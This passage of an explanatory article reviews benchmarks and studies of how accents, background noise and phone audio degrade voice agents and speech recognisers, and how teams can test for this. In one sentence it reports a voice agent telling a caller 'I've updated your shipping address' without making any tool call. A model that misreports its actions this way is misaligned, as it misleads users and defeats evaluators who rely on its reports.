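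Chance may also explain why xAI's results were better with everything added (39%) than with accents alone (30%). Ray and colleagues suggest that noise and turn-taking partly made up for the accents, but street noise seems unlikely to help a model understand a Bengali accent.

The accent condition changed more than the accent. The two clean voices were a middle-aged man from the American Midwest and a suburban woman in her late 40s. The five that replaced them were a woman in her 80s, a man from Dhaka, a woman from Sichuan, a French-speaking man from Senegal and a woman from Maharashtra in India. All five were synthetic, and the instructions to the synthesiser also covered mood, pace and sound quality. The man from Dhaka, for instance, was meant to speak slowly and sound "far away". An agent may have failed with this voice because of the distance as much as the accent. Ray and colleagues call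 the accent results indicative, not definitive.

They also had two people examine 91 failed calls and label the first serious error in each. Proving the caller's identity was the main bottleneck. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter, and they could do nothing else without the right account. Among 48 failures on tasks that most of the models completed only in clean audio, 16 began with a transcription error by the agent, but another 16 began with faulty reasoning. One agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call. Anyone scoring that conversation from its transcript would have counted it as a success, so the final check has to look at the database.

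The simulated caller made the first error in 14 of the 91 calls, so the scores somewhat understate what the agents can do. Anyone who builds a simulator should therefore read a sample of the failures to see which ones the simulator caused.

### Scores for later models

Newer models complete far more of these tasks. Sierra, which owns the benchmark, reports in its update *𝜏-voice* that the best overall score rose from 30% for an August 2025 model to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast in April 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, an independent leaderboard of speech-to-speech models, the top scores by late November 2026 were 79.9% for Phonic 1 and 74.5% for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 with its Astra model.

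Neither organisation reports these later scores by accent, and the newest version of the test, τ-Voice 2.0, could not produce such a breakdown. Its simulated caller has one of only two designed voices, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. A model could therefore score well and still fail for many callers from Dhaka or Glasgow. It is unknown whether accents still lower the scores of xAI's models as much as they did in the first test.

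Scores from different testers or different tasks aren't comparable either. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, a secondary report, says that Grok Voice Think Fast scored 52.1% when Artificial Analysis ran the 278 tasks itself, 15 points below Sierra's figure. Artificial Analysis also runs a test in which human callers attempt simpler jobs, such as booking a dental check-up. GPT-Realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model in the original study, made the correct final tool calls in 85.1% of those conversations but scored 38.8% on τ-Voice on the same leaderboard.

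τ-Entity tests the kind of detail that blocked many τ-Voice calls. In each of its 200 tasks, the agent phones a customer to collect one exact value, such as a name, a code or a medication. Each task runs once with regular audio, once with heavy line noise and once with heavy speech effects, and the agent succeeds only if it records the right value all three times. A team could apply the same rule to accents by having speakers from each group supply the same value.

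### Banking queries in CavaBench

The British bank NatWest tested recognisers with real speakers. Its benchmark, CavaBench, appeared in October 2026 in *Mind the Accent Gap*. Ninety people each recorded at least 20 queries from a pool of 200 on topics such as spending at a particular shop or over a particular period. NatWest kept 2,919 recordings after checking their quality.

The speakers recorded in quiet conditions, and software then degraded copies of the recordings. The voice and the words therefore stayed the same while the sound changed. These are the average word error rates (WER) across the systems:

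| Condition | Change to the recording | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 6.0% |
| Reverberation | Echoes from rooms with reverberation times of 0.3 to 0.8 seconds | 9.8% |
| Noise | Noise, music or babble, at signal-to-noise ratios from 20 down to −5 dB | 11.8% |
| Telephony | The narrow range of sound that a phone line carries | 12.9% |
| Overlap | Competing speakers, from 20 to 5 dB quieter than the user | 20.0% |
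| Environment | Several device and transmission effects at once, with the voice made quieter | 28.6% |

Differences between accents were much smaller. The next table gives the WER (%) for each accent group, averaged over all six conditions. "Other British" combines accents from Northern Ireland, Manchester, Yorkshire, Wales and the Midlands.

| System | Non-British | Other British | Scottish | Southern English | Average |
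|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR, whole recording | 10.2 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR, one-second chunks | 12.8 | 13.3 | 22.2 | 12.9 | 15.2 |
| Cohere | 14.5 | 16.1 | 14.8 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| Nemotron | 18.1 | 19.7 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| Nemotron, fine-tuned | 16.6 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| Parakeet | 16.2 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 16.7 | 16.6 |
| Parakeet, fine-tuned | 16.6 | 17.1 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 16.5 |
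| Whisper Turbo | 14.9 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 18.2 | 16.7 |

NatWest tested 11 configurations, and in 10 of them the best and worst groups were within 3.3 points of each other. With 20 to 26 speakers in each group, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance.

The exception is Qwen3-ASR when it receives speech in chunks. When the model had the whole recording, its WER for Scottish speakers was in line with the other groups. When it received the same speech one second at a time, to imitate live use, the Scottish rate nearly doubled, while the other groups' rates rose by only 1 to 3 points. NatWest's researchers don't explain why the Scottish rate rose so much more. Tests on complete recordings alone would not have revealed the problem. A live assistant usually starts transcribing before the user has finished speaking, so it needs testing in that mode.

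NatWest also tested how transcription errors affected the request. A language model, Google's Gemma 4, turned each transcript into a tool call with five fields: the quantity to report, the time period, the grouping, any filter and any comparison. The call counted as correct only if all five fields matched an answer key. To make the key, the researchers ran a language model ten times on the correct text of each query, took the majority answer and inspected the results by hand. The test stops at the tool call, so it doesn't show whether a banking system would have carried it out.

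Even with clean audio, 21.9% of the calls were wrong. Some of those errors may come from the language model, which can give different answers to the same text. Anyone copying this design can check by adding a condition in which the language model receives the correct text, since any errors that remain can't be caused by the speech.

Fine-tuning can narrow the accent gap in transcripts without making more requests succeed. NatWest fine-tuned two of the models on its own collection of British-accented financial queries with phone-line sound. Nemotron's average WER fell by 2.1 points, the gap between its best and worst accent groups narrowed from 2.3 to 1.5 points, and its share of correct tool calls rose from 66.5% to 67.9% (from 75.5% to 78.2% in clean audio). Parakeet's accent gap also narrowed, from 2.7 to 1.7 points, but its average WER barely changed and its tool calls did not improve.

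### When word error rate predicts success

Across the configurations in CavaBench, the correlation between average WER and the share of correct tool calls was r = −0.93. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two fell exactly on a straight line, with success dropping as errors rose. Four of the systems give an idea of the pattern:

| System | Average WER | Correct tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR, whole recording | 11.1% | 73.7% |
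| Cohere | 15.3% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron, fine-tuned | 16.1% | 67.9% |
| Nemotron, shorter lookahead | 20.0% | 64.6% |

A recogniser that gets fewer words wrong will usually get fewer of the important words wrong too. Word error rate (WER) is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist recognisers, provided they all transcribe the same recordings.

WER predicts correct tool calls less dependably within a single accent group. The correlation stayed between −0.87 and −0.98 for three of the four groups but was only −0.29 for Scottish speakers. Most of that weakness comes from the chunked version of Qwen3-ASR, whose WER rose steeply without a matching fall in correct calls. Its errors were mostly filler, which the language model could ignore. In one competing-speaker setting, its WER reached 49.8%, yet 67% of its tool calls were still correct. It also kept the word "groceries" 86.8% of the time, compared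 with 76.3% for Whisper Turbo, which had a lower WER for Scottish speakers. Because the correlation covers only 11 systems, one such outlier can nearly erase it.

A high correlation between WER and task success across systems also doesn't mean that WER can be used to compare accents. With the fine-tuned versions of Nemotron, southern English speakers had a slightly higher WER than Scottish speakers but also slightly more correct calls. The "other British" group had the lowest success under most conditions with every system, although it did not always have the highest WER. The WER gap between two accents may be larger or smaller than the gap in completed requests, and the group with the higher WER can even have more requests completed.

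Recognisers often mistranscribe the words that matter most in a banking query. "Last quarter" appeared correctly in only 43.3% of the transcripts that should have contained it, and a well-known retailer's name in 56.3%. Recognisers did better with numbers of days but sometimes wrote "60" as "sixteen" or "six". With the first error, a customer asking about the last 60 days would hear a total for 16 days, with nothing to suggest a mistake. A recogniser also turned "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" into "Hi Monte Santesco last year". That transcript looks far worse, but the assistant didn't answer the query, so the customer would know to try again.

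A more direct check is to count how often the recogniser preserves names, numbers and dates. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a set of 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 such values. Whisper large-v3 and a version of Parakeet both had a WER near 10% on these recordings, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%.

ServiceNow's researchers found a similar link in whole conversations. Across the seven cascades in *EVA-Bench*, accuracy on names, codes and dates correlated at 0.93 with the share of tasks completed. However, the sample is small, and the cascades differed in their language models as well as their recognisers. Two of them used the same recogniser, Nova-3, but the one with GPT-5.4 as its language model completed 60.9% of tasks, while the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed 46.5%. Better transcription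 alone may therefore raise task completion less than the correlation suggests.

### Why the two studies disagree about accent and noise

Accents did more harm than noise on average in τ-Voice, while poor sound did far more harm than accent in CavaBench. The studies used different systems and measures, but the contrast remains when both are judged by completed requests. The fine-tuned Nemotron fell about 10 points, from 78.2% correct calls in clean audio to 67.9% over all six conditions, while noise lowered the τ-Voice models' scores by at most 4 points.

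Much of the difference probably comes from how severe the noise was. τ-Voice keeps its background noise about 15 dB below the voice, with louder bursts roughly once a minute, while CavaBench includes noise louder than the voice. τ-Voice also applies phone-line compression to its clean calls, so comparing them with the noisy calls doesn't show the effect of compression. NatWest tested phone-line sound separately and found that it doubled the error rate on average.

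The accents also differ. Ray and colleagues replaced American voices with mostly second-language ones, and in several cases asked the synthesiser for a "thick" or "strong" accent. Most of NatWest's speakers had British accents, and the paper reports all non-British speakers as one group. CavaBench therefore provides little evidence about speakers from Dhaka or Sichuan, and τ-Voice provides none about speakers from Scotland.

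CavaBench is the better guide to the accents it covers because it uses real speakers. A synthesiser may exaggerate an accent or combine features that no real speaker would. It can also produce unusually clear speech, which would understate the difficulty. Without recordings of real people from the same places, there is no way to tell which of these happened in τ-Voice.

The tasks probably matter too. A τ-Voice caller has to give a name, an email address or an order number before the agent can do anything, and a single wrong letter can stop the call. NatWest's customers ask one question in mostly ordinary words. Repetition may help more against noise than against an accent, because a car horn has often stopped by the time the caller repeats a name, while the accent is still there. Accents would then look worse relative to noise in a long conversation than in a single query, though neither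 study tested this.

Neither ranking of noise and accents applies to voice assistants in general, because testers can set noise anywhere from barely audible to overwhelming, and accents have no comparable scale. A team can test with noise levels from its own calls and accents from its own customers to see which causes more failed tasks.

### A French accent and a noisy café in EVA-Bench

*EVA-Bench* tests accents without changing the caller's personality or way of speaking, which avoids one weakness of τ-Voice. ServiceNow's researchers had a simulated caller contact 12 systems about airline bookings, healthcare staffing and IT support. They ran 90 scenarios three times in each of three conditions: with a French accent, with coffee-shop noise, and with both. A task counted as complete only if the final database was exactly right. Automatic checks also looked for mistakes by the simulated caller,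 and 12% of the conversations across four systems had to be rerun because of such mistakes.

The average changes in task success, compared with clean audio, depended on the design of the system:

| Condition | Seven cascades | Three speech-to-speech models |
|---|---|---|
| French accent | −10 points | No significant loss |
| Coffee-shop noise | −10 points | −4 points |
| Both | −19 points | Less than 5 points |

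The accent and the noise harmed the cascades about equally, and their effects roughly added up. The worst cascade lost 17 points with the accent alone. The share of measurements that got significantly worse ranged from 11% for the most robust cascade to 87% for the least robust, so a buyer can't predict how well a particular product will handle accents and noise just from knowing that it is a cascade.

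The speech-to-speech models lost less accuracy than the cascades, but noise disrupted the timing of replies in both. Across all systems and conditions, 81% of the turn-taking measurements were significantly worse than in clean audio. A real caller may hang up before the task is done if the agent keeps interrupting, and a test with a simulated caller that never hangs up won't capture this.

Both studies tested GPT-Realtime-1.5. It lost 11 points with the accents in τ-Voice, yet none of the speech-to-speech models lost significant accuracy with the French accent in the other study. The loss in τ-Voice may have been partly chance, or it may have come from the other accents or the changes in pace and sound that accompanied them. One synthetic French accent is too little to show that these models handle accents well in general.

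ServiceNow's researchers also ran each clean scenario five times, and the results show how unreliable a single attempt is. They counted a conversation as accurate if the agent completed the task, kept to the policy and the facts, and spoke important details correctly. GPT-Realtime-1.5 met this standard in 46.7% of conversations. It did so at least once in 71.0% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing the same scenario five times in a row was only 28.3%. The calculation for the last figure is:

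reliability over k attempts = average over scenarios of (share of attempts passed)ᵏ

An agent that passes a scenario four times out of five has an estimated 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing it five times in a row. Customers who call about the same problem can therefore get different outcomes even when accent and noise are the same. A comparison between two accents needs several runs of each task, or this variation may be mistaken for a difference between the accents.

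Results also depend on whether a system is judged on task completion alone or on the full three-part standard. One cascade, which combined ElevenLabs' Scribe with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, completed 73.6% of its tasks but met the full standard in only 49.0% of conversations. An agent can leave the database correct and still fail the standard, for example by telling the customer something false about a fee.

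### Planning a test with TRACE

*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure, named TRACE after its five steps, that a team can apply to its own product. In the paper's example, a user says "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street".

1. **Task.** Define success and the prohibited actions before testing. The goal is exactly one active order for 15 Oak Street, within limits on time and turns. The agent may not place a wrong order, even if it cancels it later, and it may not guess the number.
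2. **Recording.** Choose speech that represents the product's users and requests, note any echo or noise already in it, and mark where the important word begins and ends.
3. **Acoustics.** Make a copy with one change, and work out what the agent could still know. Ivry and colleagues replace "fifteen" with silence, so the agent has to ask. If they had added mild noise instead, the number might still be audible and the agent could fairly be expected to get it right.
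4. **Comparison.** Run the agent on the original and on the copy, with the same settings, a fresh conversation each time and fixed rules for how the simulated user replies.
5. **Effects.** Score the final result, any prohibited actions, the attempts to put errors right, and the extra work for the user.

Ivry and colleagues illustrate the scoring with ten invented pairs of conversations:

| Measure | Original | Number removed |
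|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Took a prohibited action | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Succeeded (goal reached, nothing prohibited) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Completed a recovery, out of those attempted | 1 of 1 | 6 of 8 |
| Extra turns for the user, on average | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Success falls from 90% to 60%. A test that checked only the final order would have recorded a fall from 100% to 80%, because it would have passed two agents that guessed the number and one that sent a package to the wrong address before correcting the mistake. The separate count of recoveries covers what happened after the agent asked or the user objected. The user refused to continue in two of the eight attempts with the number removed.

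These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, and ten pairs would be too few for a real test. Suppose three recordings went from success to failure and none went the other way. If the change had no effect, each of the three would be equally likely to go in either direction, so the chance of all three going the same way would be 2 × 0.5³, or 25%. With six such recordings, it would be about 3%. If about three recordings in ten switch outcome, a test would need around 20 pairs to get six, and more if some recordings go from failure to success.

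The example is also easier than a real call because the simulated user's replies have no added noise, so the agent gets clear audio whenever the user supplies the number. Ivry and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss failures. In a noisy kitchen, the second "fifteen" may be no easier to hear than the first, so a realistic test would add noise to the replies too.

A team can test the effect of noise by adding it to a recording with software, which keeps the speaker the same. A natural recording in another accent usually requires another speaker, so to test accents the team has to compare groups of people making the same request, with enough speakers in each group to support the comparison, as in an audit of transcripts. The other steps of the test can stay the same.

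Developers can reuse the same recordings to test changes to the product. If the agent gets a street number wrong that a person can still make out, they might try noise-suppression software and run every pair with it on and off. The test would show whether more orders succeed and how much delay the software adds. Ivry and colleagues also advise repeating the test on cases not used while making the change, and checking that the agent can still complete the tasks it completed before.

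## Finding out why an accent raises the error rate

Developers may know that their phone agent fails more often for Scottish callers without knowing what to change. The recogniser may confuse two vowels, or it may identify the vowels correctly but get a dialect word wrong. Developers can often tell the possible causes apart by changing one thing about the speech and keeping the rest the same.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
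|---|---|---|
| Too little training speech from the group | Fine-tune one copy of the recogniser on the group's speech and another on the same amount of other speech | Only the first copy improves for new speakers from the group |
| Sounds pronounced differently | Record both groups reading the same words on the same equipment | The extra errors fall mainly on words that contain the sound |
| Different grammar or vocabulary | Ask the same people to make a request in dialect and in standard wording | Errors fall with the standard wording |
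| Rhythm or speaking rate | Change the timing of a recording with software | Errors fall although the voice and words stay the same |
| Unfamiliar names | Have each group read the other group's names | Errors follow the names, whoever reads them |
| Faulty training transcripts | Have people who know the accent check a sample of the training data | The group's transcripts contain more mistakes, and retraining on corrected ones helps |

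Several causes can operate at once. A shortage of training speech in an accent leads to errors on specific sounds or constructions that were rare in the training data, so a team may find both a vowel that the recogniser often gets wrong and the shortage that explains those errors.

Names need a crossed test, in which speakers from each group say both groups' names, because people in different groups tend to have different names. If a recogniser misses "Bhattacharya" whoever says it, and gets "Smith" right when a Bengali speaker says it, the accent isn't the problem. Giving the recogniser a list of customers' names may then help more than new recordings.

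Buyers can check a recogniser's training transcripts only if its developer used public data or has released the transcripts. According to the 2025 study *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio whose transcripts "vary in quality". If the transcribers changed dialect grammar to standard English, a recogniser trained on their transcripts would learn to do the same.

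### From a missing consonant to the wrong appointment

Many English speakers drop the second of two consonants at the end of a word, such as the "d" in "cold" or the "t" in "test". Linguists call this consonant cluster reduction. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites earlier research in which it was the most frequent feature behind recognition errors for speakers of African American English.

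Suppose a user has a dentist's appointment on Tuesday and physiotherapy for a stiff neck on Thursday, and tells the assistant to "cancel my next appointment".

1. **Sound.** The user leaves out the final "t" and says "nex'".
2. **Word.** The recogniser writes "cancel my neck appointment".
3. **Action.** The language model searches the calendar for a neck appointment, finds the physiotherapy and issues a tool call that cancels it. The dentist still expects the user on Tuesday.

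The transcript makes sense with this calendar, so the assistant has no obvious reason to ask for clarification. If the calendar didn't include physiotherapy, the language model would probably interpret "neck" as "next", and the recognition error would do no harm.

To check the cause, developers could ask the user to repeat the request with a clear "t", or remove the "t" from a recording of someone who pronounces it. If "neck" appears only when the consonant is missing, the pronunciation is causing the error. If it appears either way, they should look for another cause, such as a noisy microphone.

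### Commercial recognisers in the Pacific Northwest

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports the error "neck" for "next". The researchers used about four hours of recordings of 16 native English speakers from Washington State, with two men and two women from each of four groups: African American, Caucasian American, ChicanX (Mexican American) and Yakama (a Native American people). The speakers read words in the frame "write ___ today", and the researchers ran the recordings through four commercial recognisers in 2022.

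| Speakers | Average WER | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 20% | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% |
| Caucasian American | 15% | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% |
| ChicanX | 23% | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% |
| Yakama | 21% | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% |

Because the groups read the same kind of word list, differences in grammar or vocabulary are unlikely to explain the gaps. But each group had only four speakers, so the gaps could be due to chance. If speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the margin of error on a gap between two groups is about ±11 points, larger than any gap between the group averages. The pattern also varies by system. IBM's recogniser had the same error rate for African American and Caucasian American speakers.

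Scott and colleagues annotated eleven features of pronunciation and singled out two vowel patterns. Some speakers pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently, and some pronounce "pin" and "pen" the same. The recognisers wrote "cot" for "caught" and "pen" for "pin", and such errors were somewhat more common for African American speakers. With Google's system, five errors coincided with the "cot"–"caught" distinction for African American speakers and one for Caucasian American speakers. For the "pin"–"pen" merger, the counts were four and one.

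Too few errors coincided with the vowel patterns to support the paper's conclusion that differences in vowels drive the gap. Google's system made 2,075 errors on the African American recordings and 1,340 on the Caucasian American ones. Across all four systems, the two vowel patterns and consonant cluster reduction together coincided with at most 36 of 6,305 errors for African American speakers (0.6%) and 26 of 4,951 for Caucasian American speakers (0.5%), nearly the same share in both groups.

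Counting how often errors coincide with an accent feature also can't show that the feature causes them. The Yakama speakers had no errors linked to the "cot"–"caught" distinction because none of them made the distinction. A better method is to compare how often the recogniser gets the same word wrong when speakers use the feature and when they don't.

Scott and colleagues also scored the transcripts by individual sounds, which gave error rates 42% to 54% lower than the word error rate. They take this as support for a phonetic cause. But scoring by sound gives any speaker partial credit for near misses, such as "tess" for "test". The lower rates show that many wrong words sounded similar to the right ones, but they don't explain why one group had more wrong words.

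### Grammar in African American English

Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, compared speech with and without two features. The features were consonant cluster reduction and the omission of "is" or "are", as in "She happy" or "They almost alike". This omission follows regular rules in African American English. They took 10,036 stretches of speech from interviews with 223 African American speakers and ran them through five openly available recognisers.

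A dropped consonant mainly affected the transcription of its own word. The odds that the word was transcribed exactly were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high when the speaker pronounced the full consonant cluster. Dropping a consonant raised the WER of the whole utterance by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for four of the five recognisers this effect was no longer significant when each utterance was counted only once. For all five recognisers, utterances without "is" or "are" had a WER 9.7 to 13.6 points higher than utterances with one of these words.

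The study probably understates the effect of the dropped consonants. Software decided whether each consonant was present, and it agreed with one human annotator on 64% of a sample and with another on 41%. The two annotators agreed with each other on only 60%. Mislabeled words are counted in the wrong group, which makes words with and without the consonant look more alike than they are.

When a speaker leaves out "is" or "are", the resulting rise in WER may matter less to users than its size suggests. If the recogniser writes "They are almost alike" for "They almost alike", the inserted word adds 33 percentage points to the WER of that three-word utterance but leaves the meaning intact. One such insertion in every utterance of seven to ten words would produce the increase that Mojarad and Tang measured. Before collecting new speech, a team should therefore read the errors to see how many would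 change what the assistant does.

When the two features occurred together, their effects roughly added up. The combined effect could still be up to about four points larger than the sum, or eight points smaller, but the study found no sign that one feature made the other's effect much worse. Developers can therefore work on them separately. The large version of wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser from Meta, had a lower overall WER than the base version (42.1% against 47.9%), but omitting "is" or "are" raised its WER by more (13.0 points against 11.1). The only version of Whisper the study tested was the smallest English one, so current commercial systems may behave differently.

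Other errors in transcribing grammar do change the meaning. In African American English, "I be in my office by 7:30" means that the speaker is usually there by then. *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Martin and Tang, 2020) gives "I'll be in my office by 7:30" as a likely misrecognition. A calendar assistant might then record a single plan instead of the person's regular hours.

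Martin and Tang compared 376 examples of this habitual "be" with 2,974 other uses of "be" in the same collection of interviews. Google's recogniser got 32.7% of the habitual ones right and 71.6% of the others. DeepSpeech, an open recogniser, got 8.0% and 39.2% right. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for speaking rate, noise, the number of surrounding words and differences between speakers.

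More context widened the gap for Google's system. When it received everything the speaker said before the next person talked, its accuracy on ordinary "be" rose to 76.9%, while its accuracy on habitual "be" fell to 28.5%. One would expect this if the recogniser relied on language patterns in which "I be" rarely occurs. Google's system also made more errors on words near a habitual "be". Its WER was 55% for the words before it and 48% for those after it, compared with 37% and 35% around other uses.

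These results are consistent with Koenecke's identical-phrase test, which pointed to pronunciation, because a test that keeps the words the same cannot detect an effect of grammar. Pronunciation and grammar can both contribute to errors, in proportions that depend on the dialect. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Newcastle English in which pronunciation accounted for most errors, but local vocabulary and grammar also contributed.

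### Speaking rate, rhythm and first language

Faster speech raised the error rate in both systems that Martin and Tang tested. An increase of one standard deviation in speaking rate added about 3 to 6 percentage points to the WER of the words around "be". A recogniser could therefore make more errors for a group that speaks faster on average, even if it handles the group's vowels and consonants well.

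Slowing the speech down may not help, though. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) found that when the speech rate changed, Whisper's errors did not follow the same pattern as human listeners'. *You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) tested vowel length, which helps listeners tell some pairs of English words apart. Whisper got 21.4% of the target words wrong when the rest of the phrase gave little clue to them, and it did not use vowel length as second-language listeners did. A recording that sounds clearer to a developer may be no easier for the recogniser, so rhythm has to be tested on the recogniser itself.

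A second-language speaker's first language may also help explain the errors. Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, grouped speakers by whether their first language distinguishes words by pitch, as Mandarin and Vietnamese do. With Nvidia's Canary-1B, the WER was about 10% for the 21 speakers of these tonal languages and about 5.5% for the 79 speakers of languages that use stress, as English does.

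Tone may not be the cause, because tonal languages often differ from English in other ways. Mandarin words don't end in consonant clusters, so a Mandarin speaker may drop the "t" of "next" for reasons unrelated to pitch. Roll and Graham measured how many errors each group had, but not which words were wrong. If most of a group's extra errors fell on words with final clusters, that would suggest that the consonants were the cause. Rhythm or pitch would be more plausible if the errors were spread evenly over all kinds of words.

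Proficiency complicates the comparison further. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested twelve recognisers on Dutch as spoken in the Netherlands and Flanders. For most of them, being a non-native speaker or having a severe speech impairment mattered more than gender or region. But none of the adult learners was above an intermediate level, so the study offers little evidence about fluent speakers with a foreign accent. Even at similar levels of proficiency, learners in Flanders had WERs roughly 6 to 15 percentage points lower than learners in the Netherlands. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in the speakers, sentence length or content might explain this.

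All twelve recognisers had higher error rates on sentences of fewer than five words, and many voice assistant commands are that short. If one group says "lights off" and another says "could you turn the lights off, please", the first group may look harder to recognise because its requests are shorter.

Roll and Graham also report that the relative gap between native and non-native speakers grows as models improve, from 244% for the smallest Whisper model to 504% for the medium one. Some of this increase comes from comparing different collections of recordings. When both groups read the same paragraph, native speakers' WER fell from 3.6% to 1.0% and non-native speakers' from 11.9% to 4.6%. The relative gap still grew, from about 230% to 360%, but the absolute gap shrank from 8.3 to 3.6 percentage points.

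### Too little data, or speech that is harder for anyone

Developers often blame a higher error rate for an accent on a lack of training data. Another explanation is that some speech is harder for any listener, for example because a learner hesitates or produces a vowel halfway between two English ones. A high error rate is consistent with both explanations, but testing listeners who know the accent can help distinguish them. These listeners should understand the speech easily if the recogniser merely lacks data, but struggle too if the speech itself is hard.

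Training data for some accents and dialects is scarce. African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text, according to research that Mojarad and Tang cite, and common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream American English. Even a large speech collection can contain little speech in a particular accent. Metzger and colleagues point out that only 29 of the 1,800 transcribed hours in VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, are English in its 15 European accents.

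The argument that errors come from a lack of data is strongest for first-language dialects. Habitual "be" sounds like any other "be", and the people who transcribed the interviews didn't have the trouble with it that the recognisers had. More generally, researchers can only score a recogniser if someone has understood the speech well enough to write a reference transcript. A good transcript shows that the speech was intelligible, but not that it was easy to understand, because transcribers can replay a recording.

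*Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) offers some support from a wider range of speakers, more than 2,700 people born in 171 countries. Error rates were related to the geopolitical standing of a speaker's country of birth, even after the researchers allowed for several linguistic factors. A country's political position could well affect how much of its speakers' speech ends up in training data, but it is hard to see why it would make them less intelligible.

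The evidence on learners is less clear. Zhang and colleagues trained three of their twelve recognisers themselves, using only native adult speech, and these did badly on learners and children. The lack of learner and child speech in the training data would produce that result, but people may also find these speakers harder to understand. *Listening Effort Across Non-Native and Regional Accents* (2025) cites earlier findings that second-language accents require extra effort from listeners even when they understand accurately. A test that records only whether listeners got the words right would not detect that effort.

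Equal amounts of training data don't guarantee equal results across accents. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which a recogniser trained on data balanced across dialects still recognised some better than others. The remaining gap could come from differences in the recordings, or some dialects may need more examples because they vary more. Collecting more speech is a reasonable first remedy, but a team should check the gap again afterwards.

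Direct comparisons between speech recognisers and people exist mainly for noisy speech. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) found that Whisper and Nvidia's Parakeet transcribed noisy speech more accurately than human annotators in every condition. The recognisers' accuracy also correlated with the annotators', at 0.82 to 0.87 for Whisper across individual recordings. Noise evidently removes information that people and machines both need. If a recogniser outperforms people in noise but does much worse than they do on a clear recording of an accent, its errors are unlikely to be due to the speech being inherently hard to understand.

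A team can compare the recogniser with human listeners using a few dozen clips. Listeners who know the accent, and others who don't, write down each clip after hearing it once. If the familiar listeners do well where the recogniser fails, training it on more speech in that accent may help. If they also fail, the recording may not contain enough information, and the assistant will need to ask the user to repeat or confirm the request.

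### Different answers to the same words

A speech-to-speech model may treat speakers differently even when it recognises every word, because its input includes the accent. In a cascade that passes only the transcript to the language model, speakers with matching transcripts give the model identical input.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three speech-input models with the same content spoken in six accents and used a language model to compare the replies. Replies to Eastern European-accented speech won only 31.6% of comparisons and lost head-to-head against replies to every other accent. The replies differed in how helpful their advice was. On respectfulness, 88% of comparisons were ties, so someone checking only for rudeness would have found almost no difference.

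The effect also depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) used real recordings to measure how much models' answers varied with the speaker's accent. In a test with 24 second-language speakers, the average score on this measure was 8.25 for requests for advice but only 1.97 for reviews of job candidates. The models ranked similarly on a second collection with different accents and sentences (a correlation of 0.76), which suggests that the differences between models aren't specific to one set of voices. A buyer can therefore compare models by how much their answers vary with accent, provided the test uses the product's own tasks.

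Some variation in a model's answers has nothing to do with accent. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models on spoken multiple-choice questions, varying the accent, language, speaker's gender and order of the answer options. If swapping two options changes a model's answer as often as changing the accent does, the model is unstable in general. Smaller models tended to be less consistent than larger ones from the same family.

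None of this yet separates unequal treatment from misrecognition, since the model may give a less helpful reply because it misheard a word. To tell them apart, a team can ask the model to transcribe each recording and then compare replies only where the transcripts are correct. It should also submit the same words as text and run every version several times. If replies still differ between accents when all the words are right, and differ by more than they do between repeated runs, that suggests the model is responding to the voice itself.

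## Finding and reducing errors from noise, rooms and phone lines

A fan, an echoing room or a poor phone line can hide the difference between "fifteen" and "fifty", whatever the speaker's accent. The remedy depends on the fault, and a single recording often has several, so developers should start by listening to failed requests for signs of each fault.

| Fault | Speech cues it damages | Sign in the recording |
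|---|---|---|
| Steady noise, such as a fan | Faint consonants such as "f", "th" and "s", and the soft ends of words | The pauses are nearly as loud as the speech |
| Competing talkers | Any sound, because another voice has the same vowels and consonants | The transcript contains a bystander's words |
| Reverberation | The tiny silences inside "p", "t" and "k", and the boundaries between sounds | Sound fades slowly after the last word |
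| Distance | Faint consonants, then the boundaries between sounds as echoes outweigh the direct voice | The speech is quiet and sounds hollow |
| Narrowband phone audio | Everything above about 4,000 Hz, including much of what separates "s" from "f" | No energy above 4,000 Hz |
| Lost packets | Whatever the user said during the gap, sometimes a whole consonant | Short silences that start and stop abruptly |
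| Clipping (sound too loud for the equipment) | The shape of loud vowels, with false high-frequency sound on top | The loudest parts of the waveform have flat tops |

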